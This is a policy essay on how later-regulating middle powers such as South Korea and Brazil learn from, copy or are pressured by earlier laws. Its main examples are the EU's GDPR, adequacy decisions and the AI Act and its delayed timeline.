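# How later-regulating middle powers learn from earlier AI laws

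## What it means for one country to learn from another's law

Laws specific to artificial intelligence are recent, and a few jurisdictions moved first. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. In the United States, federal policy ran largely through executive orders, which one president issued and the next revoked. South Korea, Brazil, Canada and Australia made their main choices about AI law after the European proposal was public, with different results. South Korea passed a comprehensive law that is lighter than the European one. Brazil's legislators worked on a bill modeled on the European law. Canada's bill failed, and narrower laws followed. Australia's government planned mandatory guardrails for AI but later dropped them.

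Regulating later did not guarantee these four countries an advantage, though commentators sometimes assume that latecomers have one. *The UK has a late-mover advantage in AI regulation*, a guest column on the British technology news site UKTN, compares the EU to the hare of the fable and Britain to the tortoise, arguing that the EU wrote detailed rules for something it did not understand. That reasoning is plausible, but a government can also let years pass without studying anything and then copy the early law whole, or drop its own plans because an investor or a trading partner objected. From a distance, either government would seem to have watched first and decided afterwards.

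### Later than whom, and later than what

All four countries are middle powers, meaning countries with real regulatory capacity whose markets are too small to set world rules alone. CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, puts the UK, Canada, Japan and Singapore in this group in *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026). It says the leading AI firms are outside these countries' jurisdiction, and that stricter regulation of the smaller firms within it would put those firms further behind their foreign rivals. CERRE expects such countries to favour guidelines over statutes and to seek international harmonisation to avoid becoming satellites of Washington or Beijing. Amazon and Microsoft gave the project support or input, which is relevant because part of its argument is that regulation can backfire. CERRE also observes that middle powers have typically passed no AI-specific legislation, though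 South Korea has, so this is at most a tendency.

An early mover is the jurisdiction that proposes or passes a kind of rule first, and a late adopter is one that decides after it. The order depends on the rule, so a country can be late with a general AI statute and early with a duty to label synthetic images. What a late adopter can learn depends on how far the earlier law has progressed. A government that acted in 2022 or 2023 could read the European Commission's draft AI Act and the arguments over it, but could not observe the finished law in operation. Even in August 2025, when Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, assessed the Act's influence abroad, many of its implementing instruments were still under development, and Crum thought it too soon to measure whether the Act had set a world standard.

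Political scientists study this as policy diffusion. In the standard definition, from *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), diffusion occurs when earlier choices in other countries systematically influence a government's decisions. The rival explanation for similar laws is that each government decided independently, for domestic reasons or in response to a shared shock. For example, the public release of a powerful chatbot could prompt ten legislatures to act in the same year without any of them looking at the others.

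Similar laws are weak evidence that one country learned from another. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, distinguishes diffusion, a process, from convergence, an outcome that may or may not result from it. As early as 1889, the statistician Francis Galton objected to a comparison of marriage customs across peoples because some of them might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them duplicate cases. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, compared a model in which governments learn only from their own experience with one in which they learn from each other. The two models produce such similar patterns of policy spread that a pattern alone does not show that governments learned from each other.

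### Four ways a foreign law can move a government

Learning means changing one's policy because of evidence about how a policy worked or failed elsewhere. Gilardi gives the example of Italy's ban on smoking in bars and restaurants, which went far more smoothly than people expected, given the country's reputation for poor enforcement. Ticino, the Italian-speaking Swiss canton on the border, then introduced its own ban. Other cantons followed, and the Swiss federal government eventually set national minimum rules. Italy's reputation made the evidence stronger, because if a ban could work there, it could probably work in Switzerland.

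Economists model this learning as Bayesian updating, in which a government starts with a belief about what a policy will do and revises it in light of new data, usually becoming more certain. Simmons and colleagues add that the process doesn't guarantee that the new belief is true. After Chile privatised its pensions in 1981, savings rose sharply. Other Latin American governments took the rise as proof that the reform had worked and adopted similar ones, though it later became apparent that the savings had mainly other causes. Gilardi points out that politicians look at both how a reform affected its sponsors at the next election and how it affected the problem it was meant to solve.

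Copying, which scholars also call emulation or imitation, means adopting another government's rule for its prestige or convenience without weighing its results. Gilardi gives an extreme example from work on national blacklists of tax havens. Venezuela's drafters pasted in Mexico's legislation, including its references to the wishes of the Mexican legislature. Because Mexico's list included Venezuela, Venezuela blacklisted itself. Karch (2024), in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States*, describes officials who mimic another state's policy because they see that state as similar to their own in some relevant way, whether or not the policy succeeded there.

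*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) uses two examples to distinguish learning from imitation. A child who sees someone touch a hot burner and then avoids it has learned, because the child attended to the action and its consequences. Jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitation, since the child is responding to who jumped. The burner example also shows that learning can lead to inaction. A government that studies a foreign law and decides against having one has learned as much as a government that adopts it. A researcher who counts adoptions will miss this kind of learning, which matters here because the cases include Canada and Australia.

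Competition means adjusting rules to attract or keep investment when rivals change theirs. Corporate tax is the textbook case. All countries might be better off with higher rates, but each has a reason to set its own slightly below its neighbours', and if they all do, rates fall everywhere. The behaviour of a country's actual rivals matters more than its general openness to trade. A government worried about losing AI developers should react to rule changes in the countries those developers might move to.

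Coercion means adjusting rules because a stronger state threatens a penalty or offers a reward. Shipan and Volden recount that US states raised their drinking ages under threat of losing federal highway money. Gilardi would in principle exclude coercion from diffusion, since it is imposed from above rather than spreading between equals, but he includes it because much of the literature does. Leaving it out would remove an obvious rival explanation to learning for countries that sell heavily to the United States.

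Real decisions mix these motives. Shipan and Volden observe that when a neighbouring city restricts smoking in restaurants, officials can learn from it but also have to consider where diners will go. Simmons and colleagues find learning and emulation especially hard to separate. Officials have limited time, so they look at countries they already know or admire, and the more they rely on such shortcuts, the closer their learning comes to copying.

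### The Brussels effect

In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) named the EU's influence on other countries' laws and set out a theory of it. She argued that the EU can get its rules followed around the world without international institutions or other nations' cooperation. The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules outside the EU, and de jure when other states pass similar laws.

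In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) describes five conditions that must all hold. They include a consumer market so large that companies cannot afford to leave it, regulatory institutions with the expertise and powers to turn market size into enforceable rules, and the political will to set strict standards. Bradford contrasts this with the United States, which has long had the market and the capacity but, since about 1990, much less of the will. Only strict standards spread, because a company that meets the strictest one usually satisfies the laxer ones as well.

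The remaining two conditions concern what the rule regulates. Its targets must be inelastic, meaning that they cannot move away to escape it. Capital can leave a country that regulates it heavily, but consumers mostly stay where they are, so a firm that wants to sell to them has to follow the local rules. Finally, production must be non-divisible, meaning that the firm finds it impossible or too expensive to keep one version for the strict market and another for everyone else. The reason may be legal, as with a global merger, which companies cannot complete one jurisdiction at a time; technical, as with some handling of personal data; or economic, because a single product line costs less. Bradford's explanation relies mostly on this condition, and whether AI meets it varies a good deal from product to product. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, which analysed the AI Act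 while it was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected companies to carry EU-compliant medical devices abroad but thought this less likely for credit-scoring systems, whose markets are more regional.

Whatever its other strengths, a middle power lacks the market size to count on global companies adopting its rules everywhere. Even if it writes a strict and competent rule, they may build a separate version of their product for that country or stay out of its market. How to relate to EU law therefore matters more to South Korea or Canada than how to relate to their laws matters to the EU.

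*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) describes how company practice turns into foreign law. Exporters first adjust to the EU rule. Having paid to comply, they have a reason to lobby their own governments for the same rule, so that domestic competitors who do not export must bear the cost too. Bradford distinguishes this from coercion, since the EU does not need to threaten anyone, and from free choice, since many of the firms would have preferred a different rule.

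Siegmann and Anderljung list further routes by which the EU's AI rules could enter foreign law. Governments may use the EU text as a blueprint because they think it is good and suits their aims. The EU may also promote its rules in international bodies or make them a condition of trade. These routes involve different mechanisms among the four. Using a blueprint can involve learning or copying, while a trade condition is closer to coercion. Similarity between a country's law and the AI Act therefore shows a Brussels effect at most, and leaves open whether the country learned from the Act.

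Crum instead describes the spread of AI regulation as experimentalist governance, in which no single jurisdiction sets the rules. Regulators face a problem that none of them understands well, so they watch one another's attempts and copy selectively, depending on how similar they think the other country's circumstances are to their own. Crum thinks this fits AI better than the Brussels effect does, partly because the risks are so uncertain and partly because the AI Act is itself procedural and open-ended. Crum presents this as an argument about what to expect, but it also describes what learning between regulators would look like if it happened.

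### What a country can gain by waiting, and what it pays

Advocates of waiting usually have in mind the chance to avoid the early law's errors. If a definition turns out to cover ordinary software, or a duty costs a great deal and protects nobody, the late adopter can leave it out. Learning from an earlier law can also make drafting easier. Bradford notes that EU rules are precise, detailed and available in many languages, so a country with a small administration can in effect outsource part of the work to a better-resourced one. A third gain is compatibility with a large market. Siegmann and Anderljung expected countries that trade heavily with the EU to align with it, because requirements that conflict with the Act's rules for high-risk AI (uses such as hiring or credit scoring, which carry the heaviest duties short of a ban) would hinder trade.

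A country that regulates later can avoid an earlier law's mistakes, save drafting work, and spare its exporters a second set of rules. Only avoiding the mistakes requires learning. A government that copies the text without reading any evaluation of the law still gets the other two benefits. A late adopter can therefore benefit without having learned anything, so whether it learned and whether it benefited are separate questions.

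While a country waits for these gains, its residents go years without the protection of an AI law. People whom an automated system wrongly refuses a job or a loan during that time don't benefit from the better law that comes later. The extent of the harm depends partly on the de facto Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU standards worldwide. Where this happens, residents of the waiting country get some of the protection without a law of their own, but they get it on the company's terms and may have no local authority to complain to.

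The other drawback is that the latecomer loses any say in the model. Bradford calls foreign governments "passive spectators" of the spread of EU norms through markets. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung suggested that policymakers and AI companies outside the EU might want to participate more in the EU's process. That advice applies only until the early mover has fixed its definitions and categories. After that, a latecomer that wants compatibility has to take them largely as they are.

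Shipan and Volden (2021), in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, argue that learning requires experiments that others can observe, time to learn from them, and policymakers with the incentives and expertise to do so. Where these are missing, governments fall back on competition, imitation and coercion, and bad policies can spread as easily as good ones. Complex policies are among the cases that concern them, and a general AI statute is complex. A country that delays gives itself time to learn, but it has an experiment to observe only if another country's law is in force.

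### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a law over five years. The law has a 0.6 probability of being good, with a benefit of 10 a year, and a 0.4 probability of being bad, with a harm of 10 a year. The legislature cannot repeal the law after passing it. The law's expected value per year is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

| Choice | Years in force | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
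| Wait two years, find out, adopt only if the law is good | 3 if good, otherwise 0 | 0.6 × 3 × 10 = 18 |
| Wait two years, find out nothing, adopt anyway | 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 |

Waiting is worth 18 if evidence arrives and 6 if it does not. If *q* is the chance that it arrives, waiting is better than acting now when 18*q* + 6(1 − *q*) is greater than 10, or when *q* is greater than one third.

The one-third threshold rises quickly if the evidence is delayed. If the evidence takes three years to arrive instead of two, only two years of the period remain. Waiting is then worth 12 with evidence and 4 without, so *q* must exceed three quarters for waiting to be the better choice. Each postponement by the early mover raises the threshold for every country waiting for its results, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. Confidence in the law also matters. If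 the chance that the law is good rises from 0.6 to above five sevenths, or about 71 per cent, acting now is better even if the evidence is certain to arrive after two years.

The case for waiting also depends heavily on the ban on repeal. Suppose instead that the legislature can repeal the law without loss after two years, and that by then it knows whether the law is good. Acting now is then worth 4 over the first two years and 18 over the other three, or 22 in all, which is more than waiting can yield under any assumption about foreign evidence. The country would have tested the law itself and had some protection in the meantime. Actual AI laws fall between the two extremes, because a parliament can amend a statute but cannot refund what companies have spent on complying with it. The case for waiting is strongest for rules that are hard to undo, and weak for those a regulator can revise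 each year.

### Four tests for the country cases

A finished law seldom shows why its drafters wrote it as they did, so the cases need tests based on how each law was made. None of the following tests is decisive alone.

1. Did the change follow evidence about how the foreign rule worked, or only the fact that another country had adopted it? Simmons and colleagues treat this as the core of learning: measurable success abroad should make adoption more likely, and failure less. For AI law the evidence will often concern the making of the rule, such as a definition that its drafters had to rewrite or a deadline that they missed. That counts, though it tells a government less than results would.

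2. Did the country choose provisions selectively? Wholesale adoption suggests copying, with Venezuela's blacklist at the far end. Selection is more ambiguous than it looks, because a government that strips out the costly duties may have learned that they failed or may only have listened to the companies that would have paid for them.

3. Do official documents cite foreign results? An impact assessment that reports what a duty cost firms in Europe is good evidence. A ministerial speech that mentions the AI Act as a world first is not, since it cites an adoption and no result. Officials also cite studies after the decision to justify it, so the date of the document matters.

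4. Did the drafters fit the rule to local institutions? Crum's experimentalist regulators copy according to how similar the two settings are, and a government that has thought about this will change who enforces the rule, how it connects with existing law and what penalties its courts can impose. Competent drafters may do the same for a rule whose results nobody examined.

Coercion and competition are the rival explanations to learning, and each requires its own evidence. To establish coercion, Simmons and colleagues require the researcher to identify the powerful actor, show that it wanted the policy, and trace how it applied pressure. To establish competition, the researcher needs to identify the country's rivals and show that its rules changed after theirs did. Where that evidence is strong, a few references to European experience in a ministry's report should count for little as evidence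 of learning.

A country can learn only from what has happened by the time it decides. If the EU postpones a duty in 2026, a country that declined to copy that duty in 2024 may look shrewd, but its officials cannot have learned from the postponement. They may have had other good reasons for declining, or they may have been lucky.

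## How European data protection law spread to Brazil, Korea and others

The main precedent for expecting other countries to follow the AI Act is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on how organisations may collect, use and share information about people. The EU adopted it in 2016 to replace a 1995 directive, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It requires organisations to have a legal ground for using personal data, gives people rights to see, correct and delete the data held on them, and covers foreign firms that serve people in the EU. European politicians soon treated its influence abroad as part of a pattern of European rules spreading worldwide. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (Bhatti, 2026) quotes several of them in order to disagree. Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, told a security conference in 2022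 that European standards tend to become global ones, gave the GDPR as an example, and then turned to the digital laws the EU was preparing.

The GDPR's provisions spread to other countries, and whether a newer law can do the same depends on why they spread. One reason was that the EU could reward governments with similar laws.

### Adequacy decisions

The GDPR restricts sending personal data outside the EU, since a firm could otherwise escape the law by moving its records. A European company that wants a contractor abroad to handle its customers' data normally needs a safeguard, often a set of model contract terms that the Commission has approved. An adequacy decision removes this requirement for a whole country. After the decision on Brazil, for example, companies no longer needed the model terms to send data there, according to *Mutual adequacy between the EU and Brazil* by the law firm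 White & Case.

To reach such a decision, the Commission studies a country's law and practice, including the limits on what public authorities can do with people's data, and judges whether protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. If so, it publishes a draft. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives an opinion, and the member states vote. Once the Commission adopts the decision, personal data may flow to that country without further authorisation. The Commission reviews each decision every four years, according to Duball's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*.

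In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026), which granted adequacy to Brazil, the European Commission says it does not require "point-to-point replication" of EU law and accepts other means of protecting data if they work. Similarity still helps, because the Commission compares the foreign statute with EU legislation and case law topic by topic, from definitions and consent to security and individual rights. It found that Brazil's law had a close counterpart to the European rule on almost every topic. A country that had designed its privacy law from scratch would have to show that its unfamiliar rules protected data as well as the EU's.

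The reward can be substantial. Bhatti, though a critic of the system, cites a study in which countries with adequacy had up to 14 per cent more digital trade, partly because they traded more with one another. Some of that increase may not be due to adequacy, because the Commission has given priority to important trading partners, whose digital trade might have grown anyway.

### Brazil's law of 2018

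Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) dates from 14 August 2018. Congress had by then spent eight years on the subject, according to Legal Era's *Brazilian data protection law and its impact on compliance*. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, coincided with the last months of that work and may have hastened the vote. Judging by the text, Brazil's drafters almost certainly drew on the GDPR. Under the purpose principle, an organisation may use data only for the specific purpose it has told people about, and the Commission describes the LGPD's wording of this principle as almost identical to the GDPR's. The definition of personal data, the roles of those who handle it and most individual rights also match closely.

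The drafters and the regulator changed other parts:

| Subject | GDPR | Brazil's law and regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Legal grounds for using data | Six | Ten, including separate grounds for research, legal proceedings, health and credit protection |
| Data protection officer | Compulsory for public bodies and for some large-scale uses | Compulsory for organisations that control data, with exemptions for small ones |
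| Impact assessment | Compulsory before high-risk uses | When the regulator asks for one |
| Reporting a data breach to the regulator | Within 72 hours | Within three working days |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 per cent of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million |

*GDPR matchup*, by Bioni, Gomes and Monteiro, observed soon after the Brazilian statute passed that it is also less prescriptive than the European law and lacks recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that guide readers of EU laws. *The Legal Transplant of European Union General Data Protection Regulation*, by Derbli, singles out a provision that lets public bodies use and share personal data to carry out public policies. So Brazil did not copy the European law wholesale. The ground for credit protection suits lenders, and a fine tied to Brazilian revenue is much lighter for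 a multinational than one tied to its worldwide turnover. These changes fit the law to local interests, but they do not show that anyone had examined how the European versions worked.

Brazil departed most from the European model in the design of its regulator. A 2019 law created the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD). *Brazil's data protection failings may harm innovation*, a briefing from before the LGPD took effect, warned that the authority would answer to the presidency and lack budgetary independence, unlike its EU counterparts. Legislation in 2022 made the ANPD independent and repealed the provisions requiring executive approval of its operations and finances. In September 2025 Brazil turned it into an agency, like the country's telecoms and electricity regulators, and announced a career track with 200 posts. The EU's adequacy procedure began the same month, according to *EU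 and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (Kanstinger, 2026).

The Commission adopted its adequacy decision for Brazil on 26 January 2026, more than seven years after Brazil passed its data protection law, and Brazil recognised the EU in return. Brazil became the third Latin American country with full adequacy, after Argentina in 2003 and Uruguay in 2012 (Baladi, Lukic and Hubert, 2026, *What Brazil's Adequacy Status Will Mean For EU Data Flow*). The Commission's test includes an independent regulator, the main piece of the European model that Brazil had first left out and later added. This sequence suggests that the prospect of adequacy mattered, although it does not prove why Brazilian legislators acted. The Commission did not insist on heavy penalties; the first fines issued by the ANPD, Brazil's regulator, were against a telecoms company and totalled R$14,400.

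### Korea's reforms

South Korea's basic data protection law, the Personal Information Protection Act, dates from 2011, so it cannot have been based on the later GDPR. South Korea began seeking an EU adequacy decision in 2015. *South Korea's EU adequacy decision rests on new legislative proposals*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that the obstacle was enforcement. Korea had a data protection commission, but the power to enforce the act lay with the interior ministry, a part of the government.

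On 9 January 2020, South Korea's National Assembly amended the Personal Information Protection Act and two other privacy laws, on online services and credit information (K&L Gates, *A New Framework for Transfers of Personal Data*, 2021). The reform took effect that August and strengthened the Korean data protection commission's powers to investigate and enforce. South Korea and the EU concluded their adequacy talks in March 2021, and the European Commission adopted the adequacy decision on 17 December (eucrim, *Commission Adopted Adequacy Decision for South Korea*).

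This sequence nearly meets the requirements for showing coercion, here through a reward. The Commission had named Korea a priority and, as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Light at the end of the tunnel*, described the aim of the talks as "regulatory convergence towards the EU standards". It objected to a specific feature of Korean law, Korea changed that feature, and adequacy followed. Since the package amended three laws, adequacy was probably not its only purpose. Korean legislators could have made these changes without studying what the GDPR had achieved in Europe.

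Korea also limited how far it had to converge with EU law. According to The Legal 500's *Successful Conclusion of Adequacy Talks*, its data protection commission issued Supplementary Rules to bridge differences between the two systems for data transferred from the EU under the adequacy decision. Japan had made a similar arrangement. Such rules let a government meet European requirements for European data without rewriting its general law, so its residents' data stays under the domestic standard.

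### What counts of privacy laws can show

The number of countries with a privacy law is weak evidence of the GDPR's influence. Greenleaf (2025), in *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*, counted 172 by March 2025, beginning with Sweden in 1973. An average of 3.3 countries a year passed their first such law over the whole period, but the average since 2020 is 5.4, which is consistent with a GDPR effect.

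The IAPP's *Identifying global privacy laws, relevant DPAs* counts 120 countries with privacy laws in 2017, before the GDPR applied, and 137 seven years later. That increase of about 2.4 a year is slower than Greenleaf's long-run average. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* raised the IAPP's total after several countries legislated in late 2024. Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*, covering a later edition, reported laws in 179 of 240 jurisdictions. There are fewer than 240 sovereign states, so the newest total probably includes territories with their own laws, and much of the apparent jump may come from the counting method.

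Counts of data privacy laws don't show what each law contains or why a legislature passed it. They also miss amendments, which Greenleaf (2025), in *Global data privacy laws 2025*, now considers more important than first laws. For example, Korea's 2020 reform is one of the clearest cases of European influence, but it doesn't raise the count because Korea already had a law.

### Whether American services extended the GDPR to Americans

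The usual examples of a de facto Brussels effect in privacy are Google and Facebook, which announced in 2018 that their revised terms would apply worldwide. Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) tested whether other services did the same. The title refers to an older version of the idea, in which companies follow California's strict rules throughout the United States to save money.

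Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites, 357 of them American and 336 European, roughly weekly from November 2017 to October 2019. Many American sites rewrote their policies around the date the GDPR took effect. Between April and July 2018, half of them added text amounting to at least a tenth of the policy. These changes alone would suggest a strong Brussels effect.

But some of the new text excluded Americans. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy but reserved certain rights for users in Europe. Amazon changed the policies on its European sites but not on its American one. To measure such differences, Frankenreiter drew a random sample of 246 sites, 150 of them American, and had their policies from April and October 2018 checked by hand against nine GDPR requirements.

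| Policies in October 2018 | Sites meeting most of the nine requirements | Average number met |
|---|---|---|
| American sites, for American users | 10 of 150 | 1.23 |
| American sites, for EU users | 52 of 150 | 2.98 |
| European sites, for EU users | 73 of 96 | 6.13 |

Of the 150 American sites, 58 gave EU users better terms than American users got. Most sites that improved their policies took steps to keep people outside the EU from benefiting. In an article for ProMarket, Frankenreiter calls Google and Facebook outliers and points out that Facebook was trying to contain the Cambridge Analytica scandal at the time. Dating and pornography sites were also more likely to extend the protections to everyone, which suggests that companies extended them where customers cared about privacy.

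The study measures what companies promise in their privacy policies, which may differ from what they do. Frankenreiter acknowledges that other researchers found websites everywhere using fewer outside services after the GDPR took effect, a change that a privacy policy might not reveal. The study also had no comparison group of websites that the law could not have affected, so it cannot rule out every other cause of changes over time. Still, the gap between American and EU users of the same sites is hard to explain unless the companies found it affordable to treat them differently, which is easier with software than in car manufacturing.

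Facebook's response to the GDPR weakens the argument that a middle power can wait to legislate because its residents can rely on European law. Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook switched the provider of its services to users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from its European subsidiary to an American company. Some commentators thought it did so to avoid having European law enforced for those users. Australians and Koreans who wanted enforceable rights needed their own legislatures to provide them.

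### What adopters could have known about the costs

Brazil's law came 81 days after the GDPR began to apply. Its drafters could study the European text, the arguments over it and two decades of experience with the 1995 directive, but not the new regulation's effects on firms and users. An early critical assessment by the Center for Data Innovation, published after the first year of enforcement, found that the GDPR had harmed businesses, had not increased users' trust and had strained regulators, according to the Center's parent organisation, the think tank ITIF (2022). Whether or not these findings were right, they came too late for Brazilian legislators to consider.

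Korea's legislators could have read studies of European compliance costs by January 2020, but these had little bearing on the change the EU wanted, which concerned who enforced the law. Brazil had more room to learn after its statute had passed. Its data protection authority, the ANPD, exempted small firms and start-ups from appointing a data protection officer unless their use of data was high-risk. That may reflect concern about costs in Europe, or simply an awareness that small Brazilian firms could not afford one. Simpson notes that the Commission has since proposed significant reforms to the GDPR, too late for countries that copied the law in 2018 to learn from them.

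*The effects on local innovation arising from replicating the GDPR* (Gadoni Canaan, 2023) argues that Brazil's data protection law encouraged innovation in privacy technology but that Western firms took most of the benefit, which the law's drafters may not have expected. Data protection law creates demand for tools that help organisations comply, such as encryption and anonymisation software. The GDPR and Brazil's law both leave firms free to choose the technology and refer to the current state of technology, which should reward invention. Gadoni Canaan argues that Western firms benefited more because they had better access to research, venture capital and patents. By 2021, 17 Western privacy-technology firms operated in Brazil, up from none before the law, compared with four domestic firms.

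These figures come from market reports and have no comparison group. The number of such firms worldwide rose from 51 to 365 between 2017 and 2021, so some would probably have reached Brazil under a different law. Foreign companies also held more than 70 per cent of Brazil's software market, which suggests that their lead in privacy tools had causes much older than the LGPD. The study still shows that a copied rule can meet its stated aim while its economic benefits go abroad. Gadoni Canaan would keep the law and require companies to buy some of their privacy technology from Brazilian suppliers.

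Bhatti, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, is more critical and calls the spread of EU rules "regulatory imperialism". On this view, poorer countries accept compliance costs and data restrictions to keep access to a market whose rules they had no part in writing. Bhatti adds that adopting GDPR-style laws does not reliably lead to an adequacy decision, since India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa had all done so without receiving one. The Commission adopted its decision on Brazil on 26 January 2026, the day the report came out. The point still holds for the other three countries, and Brazil's long wait partly supports it.

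Some of Bhatti's economic evidence is weaker. The report attributes a 9.1 per cent fall in South African output between 2013 and 2018 to restrictions on data flows, but the GDPR applied only in the last seven months of that period. Bhatti also treats the GDPR as favouring data localisation, or rules that keep data inside a country. The GDPR makes transfers abroad conditional, which can encourage companies to store data locally, but it does not generally require them to.

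The evidence for copying European law is stronger for countries that have a realistic chance of an EU adequacy decision. A similar law gives them a chance of freer data flows, which the trade study Bhatti cites suggests are beneficial. It also gives their residents rights they can enforce at home, and Frankenreiter's results show that residents could not count on American companies to provide those rights. Countries with small administrations and little prospect of adequacy get less benefit for what they spend, so Bhatti's advice to write simpler rules is more persuasive for them.

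### The AI Act offers no equivalent of adequacy

The GDPR restricts data leaving the EU, and the Commission can reward a country whose law it accepts by lifting that restriction. The AI Act has no such procedure. It regulates AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU, and some whose output people use there, whatever the law in the provider's home country. A Korean company selling a high-risk hiring system in the EU would have to meet the Act's requirements even if Korea had adopted an identical law.

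Article 39 comes closest to offering a reward. It allows testing bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU to carry out conformity assessments, the checks required before sale. An exporter could then avoid hiring a European assessor, but the product would still have to meet the EU's requirements. The article does not require the partner country to adopt a similar AI law. Its value is also limited because the Act lets providers of many high-risk systems, including hiring tools, carry out their own assessments.

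Copying the AI Act may simplify compliance for a country's exporters, but it cannot get them a general clearance like the one Brazil gained for data transfers in January 2026. Brazil's legislators have worked on their AI bill without that incentive.

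## What the EU AI Act and US executive orders gave later countries to watch

Because the AI Act offers other countries no reward comparable to adequacy, a government deciding whether to follow it has to judge it largely by its contents and its results so far. The contents are easy to study, but there are few results because the Act's central duties have not yet applied to anyone, and in 2026 the EU postponed them to the end of 2027 and beyond. The United States provided a different example, a federal order that lasted less than fifteen months.

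### What the AI Act requires

The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk their use creates and bans some practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

A system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a surgical robot, that EU law already regulates and that needs an outside check before sale. Or it may serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure.

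Before selling software for sorting job applications, for example, a company must set up a process for finding and reducing risks, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and ensure that a person can oversee and override the software. It then carries out its own conformity assessment, signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database. After the sale, it must monitor the product and report serious incidents. The employer who uses the software has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and telling applicants that it is being used.

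These requirements are general and do not specify how accurate a hiring tool must be or how much bias is too much. The engineering detail should come from harmonised standards, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), the law presumes that a system built to a published standard complies with the corresponding requirements. Without standards, a company must work out for itself what a regulator would accept, so their absence is a bigger problem for this law than for one with precise rules.

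The transparency rules cover more products but require less of companies. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, label deepfakes, and put a machine-readable mark on synthetic content.

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. South Korea later also adopted a training compute threshold.

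Fines for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Legiscope's *EU AI Act Effective Dates*, a guide from a compliance vendor. For most other breaches the limit is €15 million or 3 per cent.

### Three years of changes to the text

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 contained bans, duties for high-risk systems and transparency rules, but nothing on general-purpose models. The member states agreed a position that touched on these models in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, and the European Parliament added its own duties in June 2023. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on these models. European developers, including the French company Mistral, had lobbied against strict rules. Negotiators agreed the Act's current chapter on general-purpose models that December.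 The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

A country that modelled its law on the 2021 proposal would have left out the systems that dominated the debate two years later. The gap arose because a law built around a list of uses does not easily reach a developer who cannot know what customers will do with the model. Any government could see this by the end of 2023, without waiting for the Act to apply. But this was evidence about how a rule is made, and the chapter added to fill the gap was still untested.

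### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU AI Act was set to apply in stages after it entered into force, with the bans applying after six months and the last high-risk duties after three years. In an earlier version of the European Commission's timeline, the full roll-out was to be complete by 2 August 2027.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the Act's standards in May 2023, before its text was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

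On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the part of the wider Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act. On 16 June 2026 Parliament adopted the text it had agreed with the member states (European Parliament, 2026). According to the law firm Garrigues, the Council followed on 29 June, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July. That was six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied, so companies that wanted to be sure of complying had to prepare for the original deadline even though the EU was about to move it.

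The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the adopted version, attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to member states' slowness in setting up national authorities. Its recitals acknowledge that these problems made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs as follows:

| Date | What applies |
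|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; the duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name authorities and set penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; start of enforcement for the rules that already apply |
| 2 December 2026 | New ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking synthetic content |
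| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

By December 2026, the Act's bans, transparency rules and duties on general-purpose models all applied. The EU had postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for regulated products. The high-risk duties make the Act a general AI law, and they are the part that drafters in other countries have most often had to decide whether to copy.

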